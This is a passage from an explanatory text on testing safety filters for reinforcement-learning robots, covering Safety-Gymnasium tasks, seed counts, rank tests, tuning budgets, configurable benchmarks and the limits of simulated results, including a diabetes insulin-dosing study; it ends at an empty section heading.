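| Evidence against the claim | Higher cost with prediction on Point Button, or as large a reduction on Point Goal as on Point Button |
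| Training runs | Five per version on each task |

In Point Button, the robot must press the highlighted button while avoiding hazards and moving objects called gremlins. Point Goal serves as a control because it has no moving hazards to predict, so the two filters should choose nearly the same actions there. If cost falls in Point Goal too, something other than prediction is probably responsible, such as a larger safety margin in the newer code.

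The team trains its policies with plain PPO. PPO-Lagrangian would bring cost towards the limit in both versions, which could hide a difference between the filters.

The check should also use tasks that agents can learn. Results published by Ji and colleagues show that some tasks for Doggo, a four-legged robot, are poor choices. On Doggo Button, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 3 per cent of the limit, but its reward was 1 per cent of plain PPO's.

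Once the team has chosen the tasks, it should not change them or their cost limit, because even a change that seems minor can make a method look better than it is. In Mountain Car, a classic task in which a weak car has to get up a hill, early implementations let an episode run until the car reached the top, but a later one cut episodes off at 200 steps. When Patterson and colleagues tested one algorithm with cutoffs of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps, the shorter cutoffs made its average performance look better and its runs look more alike, because they ended the worst episodes early. Shortening the episodes of a safety task could similarly hide how much cost a robot accumulates while stuck in a hazard.

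### Reproducing a published score

The team first trains PPO without a filter and compares its scores with published ones. Ji and colleagues' PPO had a cost of about 48 on Point Goal and about 152 on Point Button. If the team's PPO has a cost of 20 on Point Goal, the two set-ups probably differ, and the team should find out why before testing the filters.

A rough match to the published averages is enough, since they come from only a few seeds. But the team should take its target from the library it is using, because implementations of the same algorithm can give different results. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep each policy update within the cost limit. On Point Goal, the implementations' costs were 1.10, 1.99 and 2.05 times the limit.

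The three implementations of TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a penalty weight with an older relative of PPO, agreed better on cost. All stayed within the limit, with costs of 0.91, 0.94 and 0.72 times the limit. But their rewards were 72, 65 and 33 per cent of plain PPO's, so the team should compare reward as well as cost.

Training should last as long as it did for the published score. Patterson and colleagues recommend looking at the learning curve, which plots performance against training steps. If the curve is still rising when training stops, the check compares how fast the methods learn rather than how well they eventually perform.

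### Tuning without favouring one version

Each version should get the same tuning budget, with the same number of settings and the same number of runs per setting. An unequal budget creates a bias even if tuning doesn't improve performance. Suppose all the settings are equally good and rewards have a standard deviation of 10 points across training runs. With three runs per setting, each average has a standard error of 5.8 points. The best of five such averages will exceed the true value by about 6.7 points on average through luck, and the best of 20 by about 10.8. A team that tries 20 settings for its own method and five for the baseline therefore gives itself an expected advantage of about 4 points.

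Patterson and colleagues recommend choosing the settings first and then training each method again with new seeds. The new runs remove the inflation in scores that comes from choosing settings that got lucky, because that luck doesn't carry over. They don't correct for an unequal tuning budget when some settings really are better than others, since the method that tried more settings is more likely to have found a good one.

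The team's three versions are no filter, a filter without prediction and a filter with prediction. Trying four settings for each version, with two runs per setting on each of the two tasks, takes 48 runs. The final comparison takes another 30. This is a small experiment compared with those in papers such as *CSPO*, which tests its method against 11 others on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

### How many training runs a check needs

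Suppose the team trains each filter three times on Point Button, and every run with prediction has a lower cost than every run without it. Chance could easily produce this result. If we rank the six runs by cost, there are 20 ways to choose which three positions belong to the filter with prediction, all equally likely if prediction makes no difference. Two of them separate the filters completely, one in each direction, so the probability of such a separation is 2/20, or 0.10.

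This is the exact two-sided rank test, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum or Mann–Whitney test. With $n$ runs per version and no ties, the smallest p-value it can produce is

$$p_{\min}=\frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

| Runs per version | Possible arrangements | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With three runs per version, no difference is large enough to bring the p-value below the customary threshold of 0.05. With four, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if every run of one version scores higher than every run of the other. Five runs allow a little overlap. If two of the 25 possible pairs of runs, one from each version, are in the wrong order, the p-value is still 0.032.

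A team that tests both reward and cost on both tasks runs four tests, each of which could give a false alarm. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, advise correcting for this, for example by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0125. With four runs per version, no result can meet that threshold, and with five, only complete separation between the versions can. Naming one main outcome in advance, such as cost on Point Button, avoids most of the problem.

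A t-test can produce a smaller p-value from three runs, but it assumes that scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and three runs are too few to check this. Colas and colleagues still prefer Welch's version of the t-test to bootstrap intervals. In their experiments with five runs per group, the bootstrap gave false positives about 10 per cent of the time, twice the intended rate. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

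They also show how five runs can mislead. They compared two sets of runs on HalfCheetah, the running task, using the same code and settings and changing only the random seeds. Welch's t-test still gave a p-value of 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference in reward, 259 to 1,564, also excluded zero.

A small check is at least as likely to make the opposite mistake and miss a real difference. In another comparison by Colas and colleagues, one version of an algorithm earned 39 per cent more reward than the other over five runs each, but the t-test gave a p-value of 0.1. They calculated that a test with five runs each had a 51 per cent chance of missing a true difference of that size. When they used ten runs each, the p-value was 0.0037. A team that stopped at five runs might have concluded that the versions performed equally well.

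### Why extra test episodes do not replace training runs

Testing a trained policy takes much less compute than training a new one, but testing each policy a thousand times does not make up for training only two. In the false alarm that Colas and colleagues describe, each run's score was already an average over 100 test episodes, which measured each policy fairly well. The false alarm arose because five policies did not represent everything the algorithm might produce.

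Patterson and colleagues compare a trained agent to a laboratory rat. Running one rat through a maze a thousand times gives a precise estimate of that rat's speed, but a researcher needs to test more rats to learn about the species.

The same point follows from the variance of an average. Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ be the standard deviation of the policies' true average costs, and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ the standard deviation of cost between episodes of one policy. With $n$ training runs and $m$ test episodes per run, the variance of the overall average is

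$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{nm}$$

More episodes shrink only the second term. Take $\sigma_{\text{run}}=8$ and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}=30$:

| Training runs | Test episodes per run | Standard error of average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 3.3 |

Doubling the number of training runs reduces the standard error more than testing each policy on 50 times as many episodes. If the team treated the 5,000 episodes in the second row as independent, it would get a standard error of about 0.4, roughly an eighth of the correct value.

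Training runs can also fail outright. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN many times on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, and about 5 per cent of the runs performed very badly. At that rate, ten runs have a 60 per cent chance of including no failures, and five runs have a 77 per cent chance. A small sample with no failures overstates average performance and understates the variation between runs.

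If a run fails, the results should include it. The interquartile mean, a popular summary, discards the best and worst quarters of the scores. Patterson and colleagues object to using it to hide an algorithm's failures on a single task. In their example, some of their DQN agents had learned to jump off a cliff immediately. With five runs per version, authors can list the reward and cost of every run.

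### Reading a published check

An appendix to Han and Zhu's paper on RCSP, the planner that lost its lead on DynaBARN, includes a "scope check" of several controllers and two trained methods in Safety-Gymnasium. The CVaR+CBF controller combines RCSP's scoring of the worst predicted outcomes with a safety filter, and the CBF-only controller leaves out the scoring. Judging by its name, Goal-PD is a simple controller that steers towards the goal.

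The table gives their percentages as counts. For each collision rate, we can add a 95 per cent interval using the Clopper–Pearson method, which is standard for proportions.

| Method | Episodes | Reached goal | Had a collision | Interval for collision rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR+CBF | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0.1–25% | 0.65 |
| CBF-only | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0.1–25% | 0.65 |
| CVaR-only | 20 | 13 | 3 | 3–38% | 3.10 |
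| Goal-PD | 20 | 20 | 4 | 6–44% | 3.15 |
| DWA | 20 | 9 | 0 | 0–17% | 0.00 |
| CPO (trained) | 60 | 54 | 26 | 31–57% | 15.15 |
| PPO-Lagrangian (trained) | 60 | 59 | 31 | 38–65% | 23.10 |

For one collision in 20 episodes, the lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which one or more collisions would have a probability of only 2.5 per cent. The upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which one or none would be equally unlikely:

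$$1-(1-p_L)^{20}=0.025,\qquad (1-p_U)^{20}+20\,p_U(1-p_U)^{19}=0.025$$

The interval runs from 0.13 to 24.9 per cent. The controllers might collide as rarely as once in 800 episodes or as often as once in four, so quoting a collision rate of 5 per cent would be misleading. Narrowing the interval to about 2 percentage points either side of 5 per cent would take roughly 460 episodes. Running more episodes is a proper remedy for these controllers because they are not trained, so there are no training runs to vary.

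The data do support a large gap between the two filtered controllers and the trained policies. CPO had a collision in 43 per cent of episodes and PPO-Lagrangian in 52 per cent, and the lower ends of both intervals are above 25 per cent. Average cost differs between the two groups by a factor of more than 20.

Han and Zhu don't report how many policies they tested, so it is unclear how far the gap extends beyond those policies. The 60 episodes may have come from three policies tested 20 times each, or from a single policy. Suppose that three CPO policies had collisions in 5, 8 and 13 of their 20 episodes, or 26 in all. A 95 per cent t-interval for CPO's average collision rate, with the three policies as the sample, would run from below zero to 94 per cent. The interval in the table, 31 to 57 per cent, is valid only if variation between training runs is negligible.

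The gap also doesn't show that the trained methods failed at their task. Han and Zhu don't state the cost limit, but both trained methods had average costs below the customary limit of 25. If the limit was 25, the policies met it and training gave no incentive to reduce cost further, while a filter is designed to prevent every collision.

Goal-PD is another reason for caution, because it had collisions in only 20 per cent of episodes, less than half the rate of either trained method. If Goal-PD does ignore obstacles, much of the gap is not due to the filter. Fisher's exact test comparing 1 collision in 20 episodes with 4 in 20 gives a p-value of 0.34, so the experiment is too small to show that the filtered controllers collide less often than Goal-PD. DWA had no collisions but reached the goal in fewer than half its episodes, so its collision count is not evidence that it is a better controller.

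The identical results for CVaR+CBF and CBF-only are too imprecise to show that the two controllers are equally safe. If we treat their episodes as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in collision rates runs from about −19 to +19 percentage points. Showing that the rates differ by less than 5 points would take around 325 episodes per controller if both true rates are 5 per cent.

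The controllers may have behaved alike, since their success, collisions and average cost all match exactly. Perhaps the filter left the risk scoring almost nothing to change. Comparing the commands each controller issued on the same layouts would test this far better than counting collisions.

Han and Zhu suggest that scenario planning adds little here because the task is local and the robot can observe nearly everything relevant, and that planning is most valuable when obstacle motion is uncertain. The hypothesis is reasonable, and the check usefully reports a task where their own idea did not help. But testing the hypothesis would require running the filter with and without the planner on both kinds of task, and they did not run the filter alone on their MuJoCo bottleneck tasks, where obstacle motion is uncertain. They also write in the appendix that the CBF-only controller can match RCSP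 on tasks like the Safety-Gymnasium one, but the controller it matched there was CVaR+CBF, and they did not run the full RCSP planner in Safety-Gymnasium.

### Wording the result

A careful report names the task, gives the number of training runs and states the uncertainty next to the claim. Here are three invented outcomes for the motion-predicting filter, with wording that fits each.

If the check supports the claim:

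> On Point Button, level 1, all five training runs with motion prediction had lower cost than all five without it (averages of 38 and 61; exact rank test, p = 0.008), but neither version met the cost limit of 25. Average reward was 3 per cent lower with prediction. On Point Goal, where the hazards do not move, average cost differed by 1 point. These results are preliminary evidence that the benefit extends beyond the custom simulator.

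The last sentence matters because a component can help without making the agent safe enough. Shortening this result to "validated on Safety-Gymnasium" or calling the filter state of the art would be wrong, since the team compared the filter only with its own variants.

Suppose instead that the costs on Point Button are 44, 49, 55, 60 and 72 with prediction, and 47, 53, 58, 64 and 78 without it:

Average cost on Point Button was 56 with motion prediction and 60 without it, over five training runs each (p = 0.69). The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 21 points lower with motion prediction to 13 points higher, so the check neither confirms nor rules out a useful benefit on this task.

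The data are still compatible with a reduction of 21 points, which would be useful, so these runs are far from enough to show that prediction has no effect on standard benchmarks. The authors should also report whether the filter with prediction acted differently when a gremlin approached.

A result in the wrong direction needs equally plain wording:

On Point Button, all five training runs with motion prediction had higher cost than all five without it (averages of 70 and 52; p = 0.008). This contradicts the claim for this task. The cost may be higher because the filter assumes that obstacles move in straight lines, while gremlins move in circles. The authors have not tested this explanation.

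The last two sentences matter because the authors thought of the explanation after seeing the result. They could test it by adding circling obstacles to their own simulator. If prediction raises cost there too, they will have found a limit of the method that their original ablation missed. If they instead dropped the benchmark, or replaced it with a task where obstacles move in straight lines, readers would be left believing a claim that the authors have reason to doubt.

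### Whether a weak check gives false assurance

Critics could argue that a small benchmark check is worse than none, because a paper with only a custom simulator looks preliminary, but naming a famous benchmark in the abstract makes it look thoroughly tested, even if the benchmark experiment consisted of ten training runs.

A small check still provides some information. Suppose a researcher initially thinks the component is equally likely to have a worthwhile effect on the chosen task or no effect. Suppose also that the check has a 49 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, as in Colas and colleagues' example, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. A significant result in the expected direction then raises the probability of a real effect from 50 to at least 91 per cent. A non-significant result lowers it only to about 35 per cent.

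But these probabilities apply to only one task, and most of the false assurance comes from extending the result to other tasks or to physical robots. Jordan and colleagues advise authors to soften their claims about rankings and to present such benchmark results as examples of possible outcomes. The abstract has to follow this advice too, because many people read nothing else. It can say "also reduced cost in five runs on one Safety-Gymnasium task" instead of "validated on Safety-Gymnasium", which takes little more space.

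Critics are right that a short check should not be run at all for some questions. Five runs will usually miss a training failure that occurs 5 per cent of the time. A clean result from five runs is therefore almost no evidence that a method trains reliably, and publishing it to support that claim would mislead people.

### Whether authors will choose a flattering task

Authors can also try several tasks and report only the best result. If a component has no effect on any task and a team tests it on four tasks at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one significant benefit is about 10 per cent. The problem is worse if the component helps on some tasks and hurts on others, because the team can then find a task where the benefit is real and repeatable but not typical. Running more seeds won't reveal that the task was selected for its result.

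Writing down the tasks in advance is the main protection against picking ones that favor the method, especially if the team publishes the plan with a date. The plan can give a rule for choosing the task, such as taking the lowest level of the first listed task that has moving obstacles and where plain PPO exceeds the cost limit. A colleague who hasn't seen the method's results could also choose the task. If the team tries other tasks, it should list them all, including any it abandoned.

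These precautions do not fully prevent a team from choosing tasks that favor its method. Researchers who have used Safety-Gymnasium for years know roughly which tasks suit their methods, and nobody outside the team can see its private trial runs. The control task makes such selection a little harder, because the team has to find one task where the component helps and another where it makes no difference, and explain both results by the same mechanism.

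Selecting the task also weakens a modest claim less than a broad one. One genuine example is enough to show that a component can help on a task its inventors did not design, even if they chose the task because they expected the component to work there. A check on one chosen task cannot show that a method is generally better.

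## Can a configurable benchmark give both control and comparability?

A configurable benchmark gives researchers some control and some comparability. They can change one property of a standard environment while keeping its robots, tasks and code. If they also test the unmodified task, they can check their set-up against published scores. But those scores don't apply to the modified settings, and the effect of a change in a physics engine is often hard to predict.

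### What researchers can configure

Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym with an engine that builds new environments from a list of settings the user supplies.

| Setting | Choices |
|---|---|
| Robot | Point, Car, Doggo or any robot described in a MuJoCo file |
| Task | Goal, Button or Push, with reward for progress or only for completion |
| Unsafe objects | how many of each kind, and which kinds incur cost |
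| Observations | motion sensors, joint sensors, compasses, lidar |
| Layout | the area in which each kind of object may appear |

To change a physical property such as the robot's mass, a user can edit the file that describes the robot.

Researchers can gain some control without changing the task. At every step, the engine returns the total cost and a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object. A team testing a motion-predicting filter on Point Button can therefore see whether the filter reduces contact with the moving gremlins or only the time spent in stationary hazards.

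safe-control-gym, which Yuan, Hall and colleagues introduced in 2021, offers more control over physics. It simulates a pole on a cart and small quadrotors. Users can disturb the robot's actions, observations or motion, vary physical parameters such as mass, and set constraints on the robot's state and control inputs. The suite also supplies the equations of motion in symbolic form, so a researcher can give a safety filter the exact model or a deliberately wrong one.

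### Hidden physics in Safety-Gymnasium

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, tested a shield that adapts to physical changes the robot can't observe directly. At the start of each episode, they multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors. The Point and Car robots performed four tasks, including Goal and Button.

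To judge an action, the shield predicts the next state, so it has to work out the current physics while the robot is moving. It computes the prediction as a weighted sum:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t)$$

The functions $g_i$ are neural networks that Kwon and colleagues trained on 1,000 episodes and then froze. The weights $b_i$ represent the current physics. The shield computes them by least squares from observed movements. This is fast because there are only a few weights and no network needs retraining. The policy also receives the weights as an input.

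Because predictions are imperfect, the shield adds a safety margin. From recent prediction errors, it calculates a distance $\Gamma_t$ that the next error should stay below with a probability of 98 per cent. This technique is called adaptive conformal prediction. An action passes if the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle is greater than

$$d+2\,\Gamma_t$$

where $d$ is the required distance. The margin is doubled because the predicted positions of both the robot and the obstacle may be wrong. With $d=0.2$ and $\Gamma_t=0.05$, the robot has to stay more than 0.3 from the obstacle. If predictions get worse, $\Gamma_t$ grows and the shield becomes more cautious. The shield samples several actions from the policy and picks one of the safest that pass. If none pass, it uses the one with the best safety score.

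Kwon and colleagues prove that if a safe action is always available, the average cost rate is at most the chosen failure probability. A failure probability of 2 per cent allows 20 unsafe steps in 1,000, which is only slightly stricter than the customary limit of 25.

They also added a safety term to training, which discourages actions the agent expects to incur costs later. They compared the combined method with six constrained algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. These baselines received the true physical parameters, while the new method had to infer them. Each method had a cost limit of zero and was trained three times per task.

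For the test on unseen physics, each factor came from either 0.15–0.3 or 1.7–2.5. Kwon and colleagues report that their method had fewer violations than the baselines at competitive returns, but they show these results in a plot without a table of values. An earlier version of the paper, with four baselines, gives more detail. In that version, CPO kept its cost low but earned little reward, while PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian earned high rewards at a high cost.

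The test also added two hazards to the Goal, Button and Push tasks, so a reader can't separate the effect of the physics from that of the extra hazards.

The paper does give figures for the end of training, when the physics still came from the training range. The table converts them to unsafe steps per 1,000 for the Point robot. The last row gives the lowest and highest averages from four versions of the shield, which sampled between 5 and 50 actions.

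| Method | Goal | Button | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 33.5 | 29.4 | 133.8 |
| With the safety term | 27.9 | 24.4 | 21.5 |
| With the safety term and shield | 26.0–28.6 | 26.7–31.2 | 20.3–42.5 |

No version came close to the cost limit of zero. The safety term seems to account for most of the improvement over PPO-Lagrangian, because adding the shield made no clear difference on Goal and coincided with higher cost on Button. Three runs are too few to show that the shield did harm, and the shield may be more useful under unfamiliar physics.

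Published Safety-Gymnasium scores can't be used to judge these numbers, because the cost limit is different and variable physics alone makes the tasks much harder. In a separate experiment, Kwon and colleagues trained six algorithms with fixed and with varying parameters. For the Point robot, aggregate return fell from 25.87 to 16.49 when the parameters varied, and aggregate cost rose from 18.0 to 38.4, even though the algorithms received the true parameter values.

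Comparisons between methods within the study remain valid because the study tested every method on the same modified tasks. However, scores from the paper's two versions are not comparable with each other, because the earlier version varied density, damping and gravity over slightly different ranges.

### A safe region and a damaged robot

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) adds an adjustable safe region to HalfCheetah and to Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The region contains every state within a distance $d$ of a nominal upright pose. When the robot leaves the region, a separate recovery controller takes over and steers it back. The radius $d$ grows during training, so the agent gets more freedom.

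A standard PPO update would treat the recovery controller's actions as the agent's own, so training has to account for these interventions. SafeExplorer counts rewards from the whole episode but updates the policy using only actions taken inside the safe region. Over ten runs per environment, it had 255 times fewer falls in training than PPO on HalfCheetah and 43 times fewer on Ant. These results depend on already having a working recovery controller.

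The fall counts are comparable only within the study, because they depend on its definition of a fall and its recovery controllers. Two differences also complicate comparing final rewards with published ones. Daneshmand and colleagues define a fall as a loss of balance that ends the episode, whereas the standard HalfCheetah continues after the robot falls over. They also intend the recovery controller to stay active after training, so the relevant reward is the one the agent and controller earn together.

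In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) modified the robot in HalfCheetah Velocity, a standard safety task in which each step above 3.2096 m/s has a cost of 1. They changed which legs the robot had every million steps, over eight phases: intact, no back leg, intact, no front leg, no back leg, intact, no front leg, intact. The action vector stays the same length throughout, but commands to a missing leg have no effect.

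The agent has to adapt to each change without forgetting how to run safely on the intact robot. Coursey and colleagues found that existing methods generally failed to keep the agent safe and prevent forgetting at the same time. Methods that discourage changes to important network weights helped only partly.

This design preserves more comparability than the other two. The first phase is the ordinary task, so its results can be compared with published ones after the same amount of training. The later intact phases use the same robot, but by then the agent has also trained on damaged ones. Comparing their results with the first phase shows how much the agent has forgotten, whereas a comparison with published scores would mix up forgetting with the effect of extra training. No earlier scores exist for the damaged robots, but other groups can produce some using the code Coursey and colleagues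 have published.

### Keeping the standard task in the sweep

Researchers can build the same kind of reference point into an ablation. For example, to test delay compensation on Point Goal, a team can put a queue between the policy and the simulator that holds each command for 0, 5 or 10 steps. With zero delay, the task is exactly the published one.

The team first checks that plain PPO reproduces the published scores at zero delay. It then trains its filter with and without compensation at all three delays, with five runs per combination, for a total of 30 runs. If compensation doesn't help at zero delay and helps more as the delay grows, the result supports the team's explanation.

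This ties the ablation to known scores, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. The published scores apply only at zero delay, where there is nothing to compensate for, and none exist for delays of 5 and 10 steps, where the effect appears. A match at zero delay confirms the set-up, but the team still has to tune the baselines at each delay.

The team also has to report results on the unmodified task separately. In Kwon and colleagues' test on unseen physics, both ranges of factors exclude the standard value of 1, so no agent in that test encountered the standard robot. Their fixed-parameter experiment could have provided a reference point, but they describe its physics only as one constant set of parameters.

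Precise documentation matters because small changes can greatly affect scores. Kwon and colleagues also used HalfCheetah Velocity, but lowered its speed limit to 2.0 m/s from what they report as 3.0. Coursey and colleagues give the original limit as 3.2096. The reward at each step is the robot's forward speed minus a small penalty for large actions. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that never breaks the limit can therefore earn at most about 3,210 under Coursey and colleagues' limit, but only 2,000 under the lower one. A score of 1,900 would be nearly perfect with the 2.0 limit but mediocre with the 3.2096 limit.

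### What a physics engine still hides

Even a fully documented change may not do what the researcher intended. By default, MuJoCo uses the larger of two touching surfaces' friction coefficients, so halving the friction of a robot's wheels changes nothing if the floor's coefficient is at least as high as the wheels' original coefficient. The researcher has to check each change by measuring how far the robot slides.

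The set of states from which a system can remain safe is harder still to find. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) distinguishes the safe set, where the system satisfies its constraints, from the largest feasible set, where it can also continue to satisfy them. A robot that needs 1 m to stop but is 0.5 m from a hazard is in the safe set but not in the largest feasible set. For a point mass and a single hazard, a researcher can calculate both sets.

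A legged robot's changing contacts with the ground rule out a simple formula, and a brute-force search is impractical. A point mass in the plane has two position and two velocity coordinates, so a grid with ten values for each has 10,000 points. HalfCheetah's state has 17 numbers, so a grid with ten values for each would have $10^{17}$ points. Kushwaha and Biron identify high-dimensional and partially observable systems as the main obstacle to scaling up the methods they review.

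The boundary of SafeExplorer's region, for example, is a distance that the designer chose, and on Ant 8.7 per cent of recovery attempts ended in a fall. In those cases the robot may already have been unable to recover, or a better controller might have prevented the fall. A researcher could restore the simulator to the moment of the takeover and try other actions. Finding a sequence that avoids the fall would prove that the controller was at fault, but failing to find one would not prove that the fall was unavoidable.

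The same problem affects how researchers judge a shield. In the earlier version of their paper, Kwon and colleagues report that the shield's check triggered about 23 per cent of the time on Point Goal, but this figure doesn't show how many interventions were necessary. When agents work from camera images, a network may also misjudge where a hazard is, and the researcher can't set the size of that error directly.

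### When a two-dimensional world is the better choice

A purpose-built simulator is still the better choice when results must be checked against a known answer. To measure how often a filter blocks safe actions or lets unsafe ones through, a researcher needs to know which actions were safe. Likewise, testing whether a filter brakes at the right distance, as in the earlier braking example, requires knowing that distance.

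A custom simulator is also better when the researcher wants to vary a property over its full range. Kwon and colleagues had to exclude low damping from the Circle task because it made the simulator unstable. A point mass with simple equations has fewer such problems, and they are easier to diagnose.

A large factorial design takes the least compute in the simplest world that contains the mechanism being studied, even compared with a simulator as fast as CRAX. The researcher can then repeat the two or three most informative combinations in a configurable benchmark and run the unmodified task there too.

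A two-dimensional world is unsuitable for testing claims about legs, contact or camera images because it leaves out the mechanism in question. For these claims, a modified standard task is usually the best available option, even though its safe set is unknown.

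## What can simulator results show about safety after deployment?

Simulator results can show that a method fails even under easy conditions, or that a mechanism works when its assumptions hold. On their own, they can't show how often a deployed system will cause harm. This applies to standard benchmarks as well as custom simulators, because benchmarks are also simulators whose designers chose the physics, the sensors and the definition of cost. A policy that meets the cost limit on every Safety-Gymnasium task has met it only in those simulations.

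*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by models that process images and language, notes that most safety evaluations take place in simulation, although any harm occurs in the physical world. It concludes that guarantees established in simulation offer limited assurance unless researchers can formally link simulated safety measurements to real ones.

### What a two-dimensional world leaves out

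A two-dimensional simulator usually gives the agent the position of each hazard, perhaps with random noise. If the noise is independent at every time step, it averages out quickly. A real camera can miss a glass door in every frame. Averaging doesn't correct that error, so a safety filter that works perfectly in the simulator will let the robot drive into the door.

*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) shows how much perception can matter, even within simulation. It took driving policies trained with an accurate bird's-eye view and gave them a noisier view estimated from a single camera, along with a new control interface. In 30 episodes per method, one policy collided 12 times, another ran red lights 16 times, and the most successful completed only eight episodes. The paper attributes the collisions and red-light violations to the noisier view.

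Physical contact is usually missing from the simulator too. A point mass passes through a hazard and incurs a cost of 1 per step. A real robot that touches a shelf may tip over or knock something onto a person, so a contact that adds very little to the simulated cost can cause a serious accident in deployment.

Simulated robots also begin every episode with no wear. Suppose a filter starts braking 1.1 m from a hazard when the robot is moving at 2 m/s. With a deceleration of 2 m/s², the robot stops after 1 m, 0.1 m short of the hazard. If wear reduces the deceleration by more than about 9 per cent, the robot reaches the hazard before it can stop.

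People are difficult to simulate because they react. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) simulated a driver following a car that brakes suddenly. The default settings of a standard driver model produced no collisions, because the simulated driver kept a very large gap. The paper therefore varied the drivers from timid to aggressive. Similarly, a robot tested among people who always avoid it will look safe partly because of their caution. Real people may also adapt to the robot. Someone who learns that it always stops may begin to step in front of it at shorter distances than the simulator included.

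Finally, the cost function may not record every harm. Level 1 of Point Goal contains a vase, but moving it adds no cost, so a robot can push it around for a whole episode without penalty. In a hospital, a robot might avoid every collision by stopping in a doorway and blocking the staff. If the cost function counts only collisions, training may even encourage this.

Standard benchmarks model some of what a two-dimensional world leaves out. Safety-Gymnasium, for instance, computes contact forces, but its usual range sensor identifies every hazard correctly, and its robots don't wear out.

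### What simulated results can establish

A failure in a simulator that is easier than the real world can be enough to reject a method. If a safety filter that ignores delay lets a simulated robot with perfect sensors drive into a stationary hazard, a physical robot with the same delay will have the same problem. Researchers can learn this without crashing a physical robot.

A failure in simulation is a reason to reject a method only if the simulator is easier than the physical system in the relevant respect. A simulated floor with too little friction makes stopping harder, so a robot that overshoots there might stop in time on carpet. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructed a robot's workspace in simulation and tested the same policies in the simulation and on the real robot. Success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points lower in simulation, except in one case where they were equal. Before rejecting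 a method, researchers should therefore check that the cause of the simulated failure also exists in the physical system.

Success in a simulator supports a conditional claim, such as "if the delay is constant and known, compensating for it prevents this kind of collision". In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated drone to deliver packages on a grid shared with a second drone. Their shield accounted for anything the second drone might do. The shielded agent never broke the safety rule, even during training, and learned the task much faster than an unshielded one. The experiment shows that the shield works when the drones move as its model describes.

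Engineers can then check whether the assumptions hold for a particular system. Measuring a robot's delay takes far fewer trials than measuring its accident rate.

### Testing policies on unseen patients

A simulator can also measure how much safety a policy loses when conditions change. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) does this with simulated diabetes patients. The policies recommend insulin doses and meals, which the patient may reject.

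In one study, researchers trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms across three types of diabetes care (type 1, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one) and three age groups. They trained each policy on one simulated patient and tested it on nine others. The patients differed in characteristics that the policy couldn't observe, such as insulin sensitivity.

The main outcome was the percentage of time that blood sugar stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Another measure was a risk index, which rises when blood sugar is dangerously low or high.

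| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Change in points | Risk index, training → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 → 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 → 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 → 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 4.1 → 6.1 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 → 20.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 → 6.2 |
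| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 → 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 → 6.6 |

The targets were more than 80 per cent of time in range and a risk index below 5. On average, seven of the algorithms met both targets on the training patients, but none of them met either target on the unseen patients. A 10-point drop in time in range means about 2.4 more hours a day outside the range. PCPO showed no drop because it had never learned to control blood sugar.

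Training on a single patient made a large loss likely. Kwon, Lamp and Feng chose this design because data on individual patients are scarce, but training on many simulated patients might reduce the loss. The tests also ran for seven days, compared with one day in training, so the longer episodes could explain part of the loss unless the figures for the training patients also cover seven days. Because all the patients come from one simulator, the study can't measure the difference between simulated and real patients.

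They then added a shield to the trained policies. A neural network predicts how blood sugar would change in the two hours after each of several candidate actions, and the shield makes the dangerous actions less likely. If blood sugar is already below 60, the shield blocks insulin and gives the patient carbohydrates.

The paper's abstract highlights that the shield increased time in range by 14.2 points for PPO-Lagrangian and 13.5 for CPO among patients with type 2 diabetes who use a pump. These gains come from the most favourable of the three types of care. The average gain across all eight algorithms and three types of care was about 5.6 points, so the shield typically recovered only part of the loss.

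Among patients without a pump, the shield kept blood sugar in range for longer under PPO-Lagrangian, RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, but it also made blood sugar more variable, which is itself a risk. The shield could not make up for a bad policy, because it only adjusts the probabilities of the actions that the policy proposes. PCPO, for example, stayed below 46 per cent of time in range for every type of care.

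### Why a shield's guarantee depends on its model

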